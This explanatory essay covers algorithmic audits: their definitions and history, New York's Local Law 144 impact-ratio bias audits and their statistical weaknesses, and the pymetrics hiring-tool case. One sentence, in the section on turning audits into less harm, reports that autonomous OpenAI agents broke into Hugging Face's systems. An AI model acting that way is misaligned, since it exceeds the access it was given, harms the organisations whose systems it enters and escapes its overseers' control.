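# The limits of algorithmic auditing: compliance checks, impact assessments and disclosure

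## What is an algorithmic audit, and how could one reduce harm?

An algorithmic audit checks whether an automated system, or the organisation running it, meets stated expectations. Its aim is accountability. The system may screen job applicants, rank search results, match faces or answer medical questions. The expectations may come from a statute, a technical standard, the maker's own advertising or an auditor's view of what is fair. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that New York City, California and the European Union have passed laws requiring audits or related assessments. US federal bills would place audit requirements on the companies that develop the most advanced AI models.

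The definition above draws on Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, who add that the people making the assessment must be separate from the team that built the system, even if both work for the same company. When a product team examines its own work, Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers the terms "evaluation" or "assurance". Common usage is looser. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, point out that people now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an audit. The word is also used loosely in law. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), note that an "audit" in a legal text may mean either a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data or a company's assessment of itself. Knowing that a law requires an audit is therefore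 of little use without knowing who must carry it out and what they must examine.

### Accountants and housing testers

Algorithmic auditing takes its name, and one model of how to do the work, from financial auditing. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa notes that a company under financial audit must hand over its records, whereas people who audit AI systems typically work from outside the company, without its cooperation.

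The method came largely from testing landlords and employers for discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues write that in the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups and researchers gathered evidence of racial discrimination when there was no civil rights statute to enforce, so they could use it only to persuade. Some groups took their results back to the businesses they had tested. By the 1970s the statutes existed, and the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which testers posed as home seekers so that researchers could compare how agents treated Black and white applicants. Later researchers sent employers fictitious résumés instead of testers, varying only a name or some other cue.

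In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying this method to internet platforms, which changed its target. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general. An algorithm auditor usually examines one company's system, so there is a specific company answerable for the result.

Legal mandates are recent. The EU's Digital Services Act, in force since 2022, requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated hiring tools to commission and publish a bias audit. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) describes this as the first mandate of its kind. The New York law takes its focus on bias from discrimination testing and its use of a hired professional from accountancy.

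### One hiring tool and the questions people ask of it

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications, half from men and half from women, and buys a tool that scores the résumés and sends the 200 highest-scoring ones to a recruiter. If 120 of those are from men and 80 are from women, the tool has advanced 24% of the men and 16% of the women. Auditors call these percentages selection rates.

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks the tool or the employer against an existing standard or legal requirement. If the law requires only that the employer have the two selection rates compared and publish the comparison, an employer who does so has complied, whatever the figures are. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats checking against predefined standards as the typical purpose of an audit.

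An investigative audit has no such boundary. A journalist or researcher might submit pairs of matched résumés, notice that the tool marks down anybody with a two-year gap in employment, and then ask who tends to have such gaps. Bandy (2021) used this sense of "audit" in the literature review *Problematic Machine Behavior*, which counted only empirical studies that looked for problematic behaviour in public-facing systems. Bandy found 62 such studies, including 21 mainly about discrimination and 29 mainly about distortion, for example in search results.

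An impact assessment starts earlier, ideally before the employer has signed a contract for the tool. Its purpose is to predict how scoring by software could affect applicants and to help decide whether the employer should use it at all. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) assigns this prediction to the people who create or commission a system, and traces it to the environmental impact assessment. The report's definition also includes evaluations of a system's effects after it is in use. Disclosure means giving information about the system or its audit to regulators, applicants or the public, and does not itself involve testing. An employer can tell applicants that software will score them when nobody has examined the software, or commission a thorough audit and keep the findings private.

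In practice people use these names interchangeably, and Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, worries that they are losing their meaning. Bogen suggests looking at how broad the assessor's question is, which can range from an open search for harms to a measurement of one harm against a fixed threshold. The advantage of a narrow question is that failing the threshold can trigger a compulsory repair or keep a product off the market, which is hard to arrange for an open-ended list of worries. But an auditor with a narrow brief may miss harms that whoever wrote the brief did not think of. For example, comparing the selection rates of men and women would not, by itself, reveal the penalty for employment gaps.

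### Who audits, and what they audit

Birhane and colleagues class an auditor as internal if it has a contractual relationship with the organisation under audit, and as external if it has none. By this definition, a consultancy that the organisation hires is internal, and so are the "independent auditors" of the Digital Services Act. In its 2023 critique, the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, instead divides audits into first-party (by a company's own staff), second-party (by a firm under contract) and third-party (by journalists or researchers with no contract).

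The usual argument for internal audits is that internal auditors have better access. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework for these auditors, who can examine a system while their colleagues are still developing it. External auditors choose which systems to audit, but they struggle to get data, and the company may retaliate once they publish.

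Audits also differ in what they examine. *Auditing large language models* (2023) distinguishes audits of the model, of the application built on it and of the organisation's procedures. For the hiring tool, a model auditor would test how the software scores résumés. An application auditor would examine the tool as recruiters use it, with its default settings and its cut-off at 200. An auditor of the organisation would ask who approved the purchase, what records the employer keeps and who deals with complaints.

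Audits of the same software can reach different results depending on the settings tested. Vecchione and colleagues recount how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's face recognition product and found that it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not used the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the product's default setting of 80%. Amazon may have been right about how well the model could perform at its best, and the ACLU about how it would perform for a police department that kept the default.

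### From an audit to less harm

For an audit to lessen harm by way of its findings, several people have to do several things, more or less in order. In the case of the hiring tool:

1. Somebody chooses the expectations. A legislature might settle on comparing selection rates by sex and race, and leave out disability.
2. The vendor or the employer gives the auditor access, or the auditor finds a way to test the tool from outside.
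3. The auditor measures something.
4. The auditor reaches a finding, for instance that the tool advances women at two-thirds the rate of men.
5. Somebody beyond the audit team learns of the finding.
6. Somebody with power over the tool acts: the employer's head of hiring, a regulator, a judge, a large customer.
7. The vendor changes the tool, or recruiters change how they use it, or the employer drops it.

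The auditor performs steps 3 and 4 and some of step 5. An investigative auditor also picks the expectations. Other parties, often including the company under audit, handle the rest. Goyal and colleagues give a recent example of how much can depend on step 2. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions that the parties had agreed on beforehand, and they could not query the main model involved.

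Descriptions of algorithmic auditing tend to leave out the last step, which is updating the AI system. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes accountability as a chain that runs from a request for information, through a response, discussion, judgment and sanction, to an update of the system. Kun compares this chain with the seven stages of an audit that Victor Ojewale and colleagues drew up from interviews and a review of 435 auditing tools. Those stages begin with discovering harms and end with communicating the results and campaigning on them, and none corresponds to the update. Kun takes the update to be a result of sanctions, and holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), by Ojewale and colleagues, also calls the passage from audit to accountability "far from a given reality".

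Metaxa counts an investigation of SABRE, American Airlines' computerised reservation system, among the earliest AI audits. The airline launched SABRE in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States were using it to book flights on most airlines. Agents and rival carriers noticed that the first flight on the screen was often one of American's, and often longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The rivals compiled data on the pattern, and federal authorities investigated. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, testified that the company had built the system to favour its own flights. The airline still defended the practice, and it took a regulator to constrain it. Sandvig and colleagues report that in 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked, and according to Metaxa the Board eventually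 banned "display bias".

### Deterrence, evidence and choice

An audit might also do good through deterrence, even if nobody repairs a system in response to a particular finding, because a company that expects scrutiny may fix problems beforehand. Kun takes this argument from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who observed that officials anticipate bad verdicts and adjust their policies in advance. There is a little evidence for it in New York, where auditors told Groves that Local Law 144 had led some companies to adopt broader good practices they might otherwise have skipped. That evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from people who work in the trade. Deterrence also depends on a bad result having consequences for the company.

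Audits can supply evidence for lawsuits and regulation. The 1970s housing studies influenced federal policy, and lawyers have long used discrimination tests in court. Sandvig and colleagues explain that researchers kept such tests deliberately simple, assigning testers by coin toss and reporting plain percentages, so that a judge could follow them. Auditing expertise can also help in settlements. Metaxa recalls a lawyer negotiating with a large social media platform over content filters that allegedly discriminated against some users. The platform told him it could neither reduce the bias nor track improvement. Metaxa told him that improvement was possible, and which evaluations to demand as proof.

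An audit can also inform the choices of the people affected. When Metaxa's group tested chatbots on US abortion law, the answers were right about 78% of the time on average, but only 44% of the time for North Dakota, against 99% for Vermont. Somebody in North Dakota who hears of this can check the law with another source. Job applicants have a harder choice, because a woman who reads that an employer's hiring tool favours men can decline to apply, but she then misses out on the job and the tool stays the same. Employers choosing a tool have more leverage, and Metaxa encourages them to ask for an audit before signing a contract.

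### Mitigation, or information?

People who write about audits disagree over how much of any reduction in harm to credit to the audit itself. *Auditing AI* (MIT Press, 2026) takes the hopeful view. Its eleven authors, including Metaxa, write as the Marquand House Collective, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes the book on its website (2026) as a roadmap for using audits to change products and policies. One of its cases is LYFT, a system for ranking patients who need a kidney transplant. According to HASTAC's review of the book (2026), auditors measured differences by age, gender, geography and race, and their results forced an argument about who should get the chance to live longer. On this view, audits are a means of mitigation, which means making harm less likely or less severe. This is plausible because an employer is unlikely to correct a disparity that nobody has measured, and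 a legislature can attach consequences to a bad result.

Diakopoulos, writing in November 2026, argues that audits produce information, and that accountability follows only if "forums" understand and use it. Forums are his term for bodies such as regulators, courts or citizens' groups that can hold a company to account. How much influence the information has depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods, because a company will attack a weak method before it responds to the finding. Groves likewise calls audits necessary but not sufficient, since developers do not always act on the results.

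The best evidence for this more guarded view comes from Birhane and colleagues, who collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and also examined work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. They judged concrete consequences, such as a recall, a redesign or a ban, to be "fairly uncommon". This is evidence against assuming that problems are automatically fixed once an audit finds them. It is weaker evidence about mandatory audits, because academics usually have no regulator waiting for their results.

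Some critics think audits can cause harm. Goodman and Tréhu warn of audit washing, in which a company uses a weak or narrow audit to make an inadequate system look trustworthy. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, repeats the warning that poor audits can lend credibility to systems that do not work. The AI Now Institute objects to the whole approach. It argues that audits and impact assessments regulate procedure, so companies can absorb them as a cost of doing business while firmer rules that forbid a practice outright drop off the agenda.

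The hopeful and guarded views are closer than they sound. Diakopoulos cites *Auditing AI* for his definition of an audit and agrees that audits can help organisations reduce risk, and the book has a chapter called "After the Audit". The remaining disagreement is about what makes anyone act. Bogen found that nearly all the goals people set for AI assessments presume that institutions will be motivated to mitigate the risks, but that ideas about what would motivate them differ dramatically. A legislator who thinks of audits as mitigation may be content to require an audit from the employer that uses the hiring tool. On Diakopoulos's account, the legislator must also decide who will read the result and what that person must do on learning that women advance at two-thirds the rate of men.

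## What does a legally required bias audit establish?

A compliance audit can establish no more than the underlying rule requires. New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful example because the city has specified the calculation in full and researchers have collected the results. Employers and employment agencies must have an independent auditor repeat the bias audit every year that a hiring tool is in use. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rule and enforces it. The law requires much less than NBC News suggested in the summer of 2023, when it told readers that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

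### The tools and jobs it covers

The New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* (2021) applies to software that issues a score, classification or recommendation and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase as relying on the tool's output alone, weighting it more heavily than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions reached some other way. A recruiter who gives the tool's score the same weight as the cover letter is therefore not covered by the law, even if the score decides most close cases.

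The computer must also have worked out, at least in part, which inputs matter and how much. A scoring sheet whose weights a manager chose by hand would be exempt. Early screening counts as an employment decision, so an employer cannot avoid the law by leaving the final choice to a person. But according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied. The job must have some tie to an office in the city.

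The required calculations compare applicants by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age, disability or pregnancy. According to Gerchick and colleagues, Groves's study of the public comments on the draft rule found that industry lobbying shaped both this omission and the definition of a covered tool. Each employer decides whether its tool meets the definition, and most large employers have published nothing.

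### From applicants' records to a ratio

The auditor normally uses historical data, which are records of how the tool has treated real applicants. These records may come from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. DCWP does not require the employers in the pool to be filling similar jobs. If there is too little historical data for "a statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined that phrase or set any standard for test data, though the summary must explain where the data came from.

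For each group, the auditor then calculates two numbers:

selection rate = applicants in the group who advance ÷ all applicants in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The women's impact ratio is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8, and the men's is 1. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. DCWP's first worked example has 23 ratios for one tool. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate.

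Many tools score every applicant and let the employer choose the cut-off. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score and calculates the share of each group above it. This "scoring rate" replaces the selection rate in the formula. Gerchick and colleagues point out that a comparison at the median may not resemble one at any cut-off employers actually use. The résumé-scoring tool in the previous section advanced 16% of the women and 24% of the men, a ratio of 0.67 at the real cut-off. If half of the women and half of the men scored above the median, the bias audit would give a ratio of 1 for the same tool and the same people. In comments on the draft, posted on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the auditing firm Holistic AI said that the measure can also be misleading when scores cluster around two separate levels.

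The employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, or link to one there. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the size, rate and ratio of each group, the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer can keep the rest of the auditor's report private.

### No pass mark

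Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. DCWP's second worked example concerns a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", on which 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, a ratio of 0.33. The department presents this as an example of a proper audit and attaches no consequence to the ratio. DCWP also addresses whether an employer must stop using a tool whose audit seems to indicate a disparate impact, and says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Under this law, the city can fine an employer for skipping the audit or failing to publish the summary, but not for the results.

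The 0.8 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines of 1978. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many federal workplace civil rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb". People apply it to New York's audits because they have no better threshold.

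A bad ratio could still matter under other laws. The New York City Council preserved candidates' right to sue, and DCWP refers claims of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* connects the audits to an amended state human rights law, under which an employer can be liable for a practice with a discriminatory effect. The employer can defend the practice as a business necessity, but this defence fails if a less discriminatory practice would have served the same need. An audit with a ratio of 0.6 would be relevant to such a case but far from enough to decide it.

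The city does not appear to have changed the audit requirements in 2026. DCWP's main page on the subject, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists only the 2021 law and the rule that took effect in 2023. The only numbered new law on the subject in 2026, Local Law 25, is the New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders research into how these tools affect employees. But WilmerHale's client alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department now has more money, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decision-making, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the commissioner's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing city laws. Stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 would presumably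 produce more audits, but employers would still not face a city fine for a low ratio.

### Could the difference be chance?

An impact ratio contains no information about how many people applied. Four women in ten and 400 women in 1,000 produce the same figure, though one extra success would change the smaller case a great deal. The usual remedy is a two-sample significance test. Write p₁ and p₂ for the selection rates of two groups, n₁ and n₂ for the number of applicants in each, and p for the selection rate of both groups taken together. Then:

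z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The top line is the gap between the groups. The bottom line is the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by luck if both groups had the same chance of advancing. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is statistically significant, because luck alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the gap is 0.10 and the pooled rate p is 0.45. The standard error is about 0.070 and z is about 1.4, which is not statistically significant. If 250 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women advance, the standard error falls to about 0.031 and z rises to about 3.2, a result that chance alone would produce fewer than two times in a thousand. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases, just high enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

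Applying the test to the résumé-screening example in DCWP's rule shows that the two measures can disagree in either direction.

| Groups compared | Number advancing | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, small sample | 50 of 100; 40 of 100 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| Men and women, larger sample | 250 of 500; 200 of 500 | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| White and Black applicants (DCWP) | 412 of 797; 170 of 390 | 0.84 | 2.6 |
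| White men and Native American women (DCWP) | 215 of 412; 7 of 17 | 0.79 | 0.9 |

The ratio for Black applicants is well above 0.8, but the gap is too large to attribute confidently to chance. The ratio for Native American women is below 0.8, but it would have been 0.90 if one more of the 17 women had advanced.

Significance testing has its own weakness, because almost any gap passes the threshold in a very large sample. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, told DCWP that it received 368,536 applications in a single year. If half had come from men and half from women, selection rates of 50% and 49.5% would give a z-score of about 3 and an impact ratio of 0.99. Few people would call that a serious disparity. An auditor who checks 23 ratios should also expect an occasional false alarm.

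Always comparing against the most selected group is also a problem when a table has many small groups, because the highest rate may be due to luck. In the "culture fit" example, Hispanic men share the top rate of 75% with Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, a group of only four. If the Hispanic men had done slightly worse, every other group would have been compared with those four men.

The ratio measures the size of a disparity, and z measures how easily chance could explain it. Of the two, Local Law 144 requires only the ratio. But for a tool that selects applicants, the published summary must also include the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group, so readers can calculate z themselves.

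### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of position as one audit. Fifty-three percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

The 53% figure sounds worse than it is, because an audit may contain two dozen ratios and a single low one puts it in that group. When the researchers treated each breakdown (by sex, by race, or by both together) as a separate set of results, 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.8, and none of those was a breakdown by sex alone. In 41% of the low-ratio results, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. In the rest, the researchers saw no clear pattern in which groups did badly. An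 earlier and smaller study by Lucas Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. The two studies are compatible, because a few low ratios scattered across many tables will affect a large share of them.

The usefulness of any of these ratios depends on the data behind it. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Pooling data from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5, while the other employers in the pool advance 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled ratio is 0.95, and the first employer can publish that figure. Pooling may also explain a pattern the researchers called "silent duplicates". Audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens,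 Pfizer and Burlington, seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses, but the documents did not disclose this.

Another 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with random.uniform, a Python function that picks a random number from a given range. If every group's scores come from the same range, the groups will score about equally, however the tool treats real applicants. In another case, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that such results have any relationship to the tool's effects in practice. Yet the rule permits test data when there is too little historical data, and the department has set no standard that would exclude random numbers.

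Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. An impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so it can never be above 1, but 54% of the audits reported at least one that was. Most of these audits were by DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining results sometimes compared groups with one that was not the most selected. The researchers also could not find which job the employer used the tool for in 62% of audits, or the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86%.

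Companies still described the results favorably. One dashboard marked every result green, for "clear", based on test data alone. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though the vast majority of applicants had no recorded race or sex. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any point.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the others. The rule requires auditors to count them but exclude them from the ratios. DCWP also forbids auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex, for instance with software, which avoids errors from wrong guesses but leaves the data missing.

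Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much the gap could matter by working out the highest and lowest selection rates that each group might really have had. Let x be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. In the group of interest, let a be the number of known applicants and s the number of those who advanced. At one extreme, all x belong to the group and none of them advanced. At the other, all x belong to it and every one of them advanced. So:

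s ÷ (a + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Suppose 40 of 100 known women advanced and there are 50 applicants of unknown sex. The women's true selection rate lies between 27% (40/150) and 60% (90/150). The researchers divided both ends of this range by the highest selection rate reported for any group to get a range for the impact ratio. If that highest rate is 50%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, while the published audit would show 0.8.

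Calculated this way, 70% of the impact ratios in audits that disclosed the missing numbers could have been below 0.8. A ratio would be at its lower limit only if everybody who withheld their details belonged to the same group and the tool rejected all of them. The researchers applied this assumption to each group in turn, but it cannot be true of all the groups at once, because the same 50 people cannot all be women for the women's ratio and all be men for the men's. The 70% is therefore not an estimate of how many tools have a hidden disparity.

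The researchers agree that their assumption is unlikely to hold, and they also tried a milder one, in which the unknown applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If the known applicants are 100 men and 100 women, 25 of the 50 unknown applicants would be women, and the women's true rate would lie between 40/125 and 65/125, or 32% and 52%. On this assumption, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 falls to 28%. That may be too low, because the researchers doubt, based on the literature on demographic data in hiring, that people who decline to state their race or sex resemble those who do. The 28% and the earlier, higher share both include ratios that were below 0.8 as published.

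Auditors could narrow the range without asking applicants for more information, because they know how many of the unknown applicants advanced. The rule does not require them to publish that number, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that they do. If 20 of the 50 advanced in the example above, the women's rate is lowest when those 20 are all men and the other 30 are all women, which gives 40/130, or 31%. It is highest when the 20 are all women and the other 30 are all men, which gives 60/120, or 50%. Publishing the number would cut the width of the range from 33 percentage points to 19.

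### The case for a narrow calculation

The best defence of audits like these comes from people who perform them. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Khoa Lam, Benjamin Lange and colleagues propose a "criterion audit", modelled on financial auditing, and use Local Law 144 to show how it would work. Its appeal is that if the criteria are specific enough, two competent auditors who examine the same evidence should reach the same result, and readers can compare one company's figures with another's. Auditors who are free to choose what to investigate might discover more, but two such audits of different hiring tools may have no finding in common.

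The New York audits give this argument some support. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits by at least 11 auditors in one dataset only because the law required roughly the same calculation in each. But the results are hard to compare because the city standardised the formula and left the choice of data open. A ratio of 0.9 from one employer's own applicants for one job is not comparable with a ratio of 0.9 from a dozen employers' applicants for unknown jobs, still less with one from random numbers. Comparisons over time are also hard. The researchers found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, but without version numbers they could not tell whether a changed ratio meant that the tool had changed.

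The critics' remedies would mostly make the audits more standardised. Gerchick and colleagues want a common format, a public register, a version number for each tool, limits that allow for missing data, and measurements of disparity at every possible cut-off score. They also note, following Lam and colleagues, that financial auditors must reach a determination in each audit, and suggest that auditors of hiring tools do the same under published guidelines instead of setting their own standard for a pass. So it is hard to blame the weakness of Local Law 144 on its use of a defined calculation. A legislator could keep the calculation and specify the data much more tightly.

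### What a reader may infer

Suppose a woman applying for a job reads in the employer's audit summary that the impact ratio for women is 0.95. If the auditor followed the rule and used historical data, she can infer that among past applicants who gave their sex, women advanced at nearly the same rate as men, or scored above the median nearly as often. She can apply this to the employer only if the summary shows that most of the records were its own, and to the job she wants only if the records come from similar jobs. She learns nothing about how the tool treats people her age or people with disabilities.

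A ratio of 0.6 for women would deserve more attention, particularly if the groups were large and few applicants were of unknown sex. It would show that women in those records fared worse than men, which would give a reader, regulator or lawyer a reason to ask why. It would not show that the tool caused the difference, because the men and women may have differed in ways that matter for the work, or establish whether the employer had broken discrimination law. If the summary rests on test data, the reader has to find out how the auditor produced the data before drawing any conclusion, and if the scores came from a random-number function, the summary supports no conclusion about the tool.

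## Can a system pass its audit and still harm people?

A system can pass its audit and still harm people, even if the auditor follows every rule and calculates correctly. The clearest case is pymetrics, which sells screening software to large employers. The company had published bias figures for its models and let university researchers inspect its code. Sarah Bana of Chapman University, who later helped analyse its records, told HR Dive she had expected its algorithms to be an example of best practice.

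### Adding different jobs together

People who apply to a pymetrics client play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics has at least 50 current employees play the games, then trains a model to distinguish their play from that of random people in its database. The model scores every applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5.

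In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. They treated the model's "do not recommend" rating as a rejection, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to go back to those with that rating.

With all the jobs pooled, the results look acceptable. Pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing the Black rate by the white rate gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues also report an average ratio of 0.84 across positions. Both are above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, and pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in its own pooled analysis.

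A pooled ratio can be correct and still misleading. Suppose an employer fills two jobs, with 100 men and 100 women applying for each:

| Job | Men advancing | Women advancing | Ratio of lower rate to higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Receptionist | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs pooled | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

A woman applying for a driving job is half as likely as a man to advance, and she gains nothing from the software favouring other women for a different job. In practice, the disparities may not cancel out exactly. The pymetrics case was closer to the dilution that can occur when several employers pool their data for a New York audit.

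Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. By that definition, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions attracted many applicants, so they received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants (39,986). If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of those applications. For Asian applicants, 5.32% of positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.74% of their applications.

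Pooling positions by occupation still hid adverse impact. Across 34 management positions, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but five of those positions showed adverse impact. New York's guidance on Local Law 144 does not address this problem, and Bommasani and colleagues read the city's worked example as an instruction to merge the data.

### How firm the 10.62% is

The percentage represents 82 of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, incorrectly describes it as a share of all the jobs in the dataset. Lichtenberg also reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

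Before the researchers allowed for chance, the count was 136 positions, or 17.6%. With hundreds of tests, false alarms add up, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This ranks the m test results by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, starting with the smallest. It then finds the largest k for which

pₖ ≤ (k ÷ m) × 0.05

and keeps only the first k results. On average, no more than about 5% of the results it keeps should be false alarms. The researchers add that the uncorrected count may matter just as much to a regulator, who might investigate a single employer and have no interest in the other 771 positions.

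Missing data are a more serious limitation. Only 40.2% of applicants stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the harm, because they could not count affected applicants who left the question blank and had to drop positions where fewer than 30 people answered it. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but less certain for the ratios, which missing answers can distort in either direction, as in the New York audits. The dataset is also global, so the researchers were applying an American legal standard to many people whom American law may not cover. London is the most common city in the data, and only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, though more than half gave none.

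The researchers also could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served each employer equally well, which would matter if an employer defended its model as a business necessity. But their results show that an employer could not have learned from the pooled figures that its own model might be among the 82.

### The same applicant, rejected repeatedly

Examining one position at a time misses harms that appear only across employers. Pymetrics stores an applicant's gameplay and reuses it for up to 330 days, so a person with an unusual style of play may score badly at one company after another. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of the 522 who applied to ten. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection, and found it more often than they would expect if the decisions were independent.

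Differences in applicants' qualifications may explain some of the excess, since a weak applicant would be rejected repeatedly even by unconnected employers. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious résumés to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejection in that experiment was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. But the economists had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, so the comparison cannot rule out differences in quality between pymetrics applicants.

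The researchers then had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants on 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results received a recommendation from at least 52 models. But an applicant would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. An auditor could not discover any of this from a single employer's records.

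### The audit that pymetrics passed

In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe their audit of pymetrics in the summer of 2020. Wilson explains in *Algorithm Audits* that pymetrics paid Northeastern University for the work under a contract that reserved the team's right to publish. The team mainly examined whether the company's code correctly applied the four-fifths rule to each new model before release.

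The team received a blank template and completed code notebooks for seven models, and the data for one of them. They found that the code calculated the ratios correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They tampered with the data on current employees to try to get a biased model approved, but failed. They also approved of the company's human review procedure, in which one data scientist completed a checklist of more than 100 questions and another checked it. They were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to the limits they had set out.

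This result is compatible with the later one. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players with equal numbers from each racial group. Bommasani and colleagues studied actual applicants. If Black applicants for a particular job play differently from Black players in the reference group, a model can pass the test and then produce a low ratio in use. Wilson and colleagues saw this risk and were somewhat reassured by the company's practice of retesting models on real applicants, but their audit did not cover that retesting.

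The 2020 auditors had also agreed in advance not to examine combinations of race and sex. When Bommasani and colleagues examined these combinations, they found that 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The auditors disclosed all these exclusions, but Bana worries that customers do not read that far and tend to take a vendor's audit at face value.

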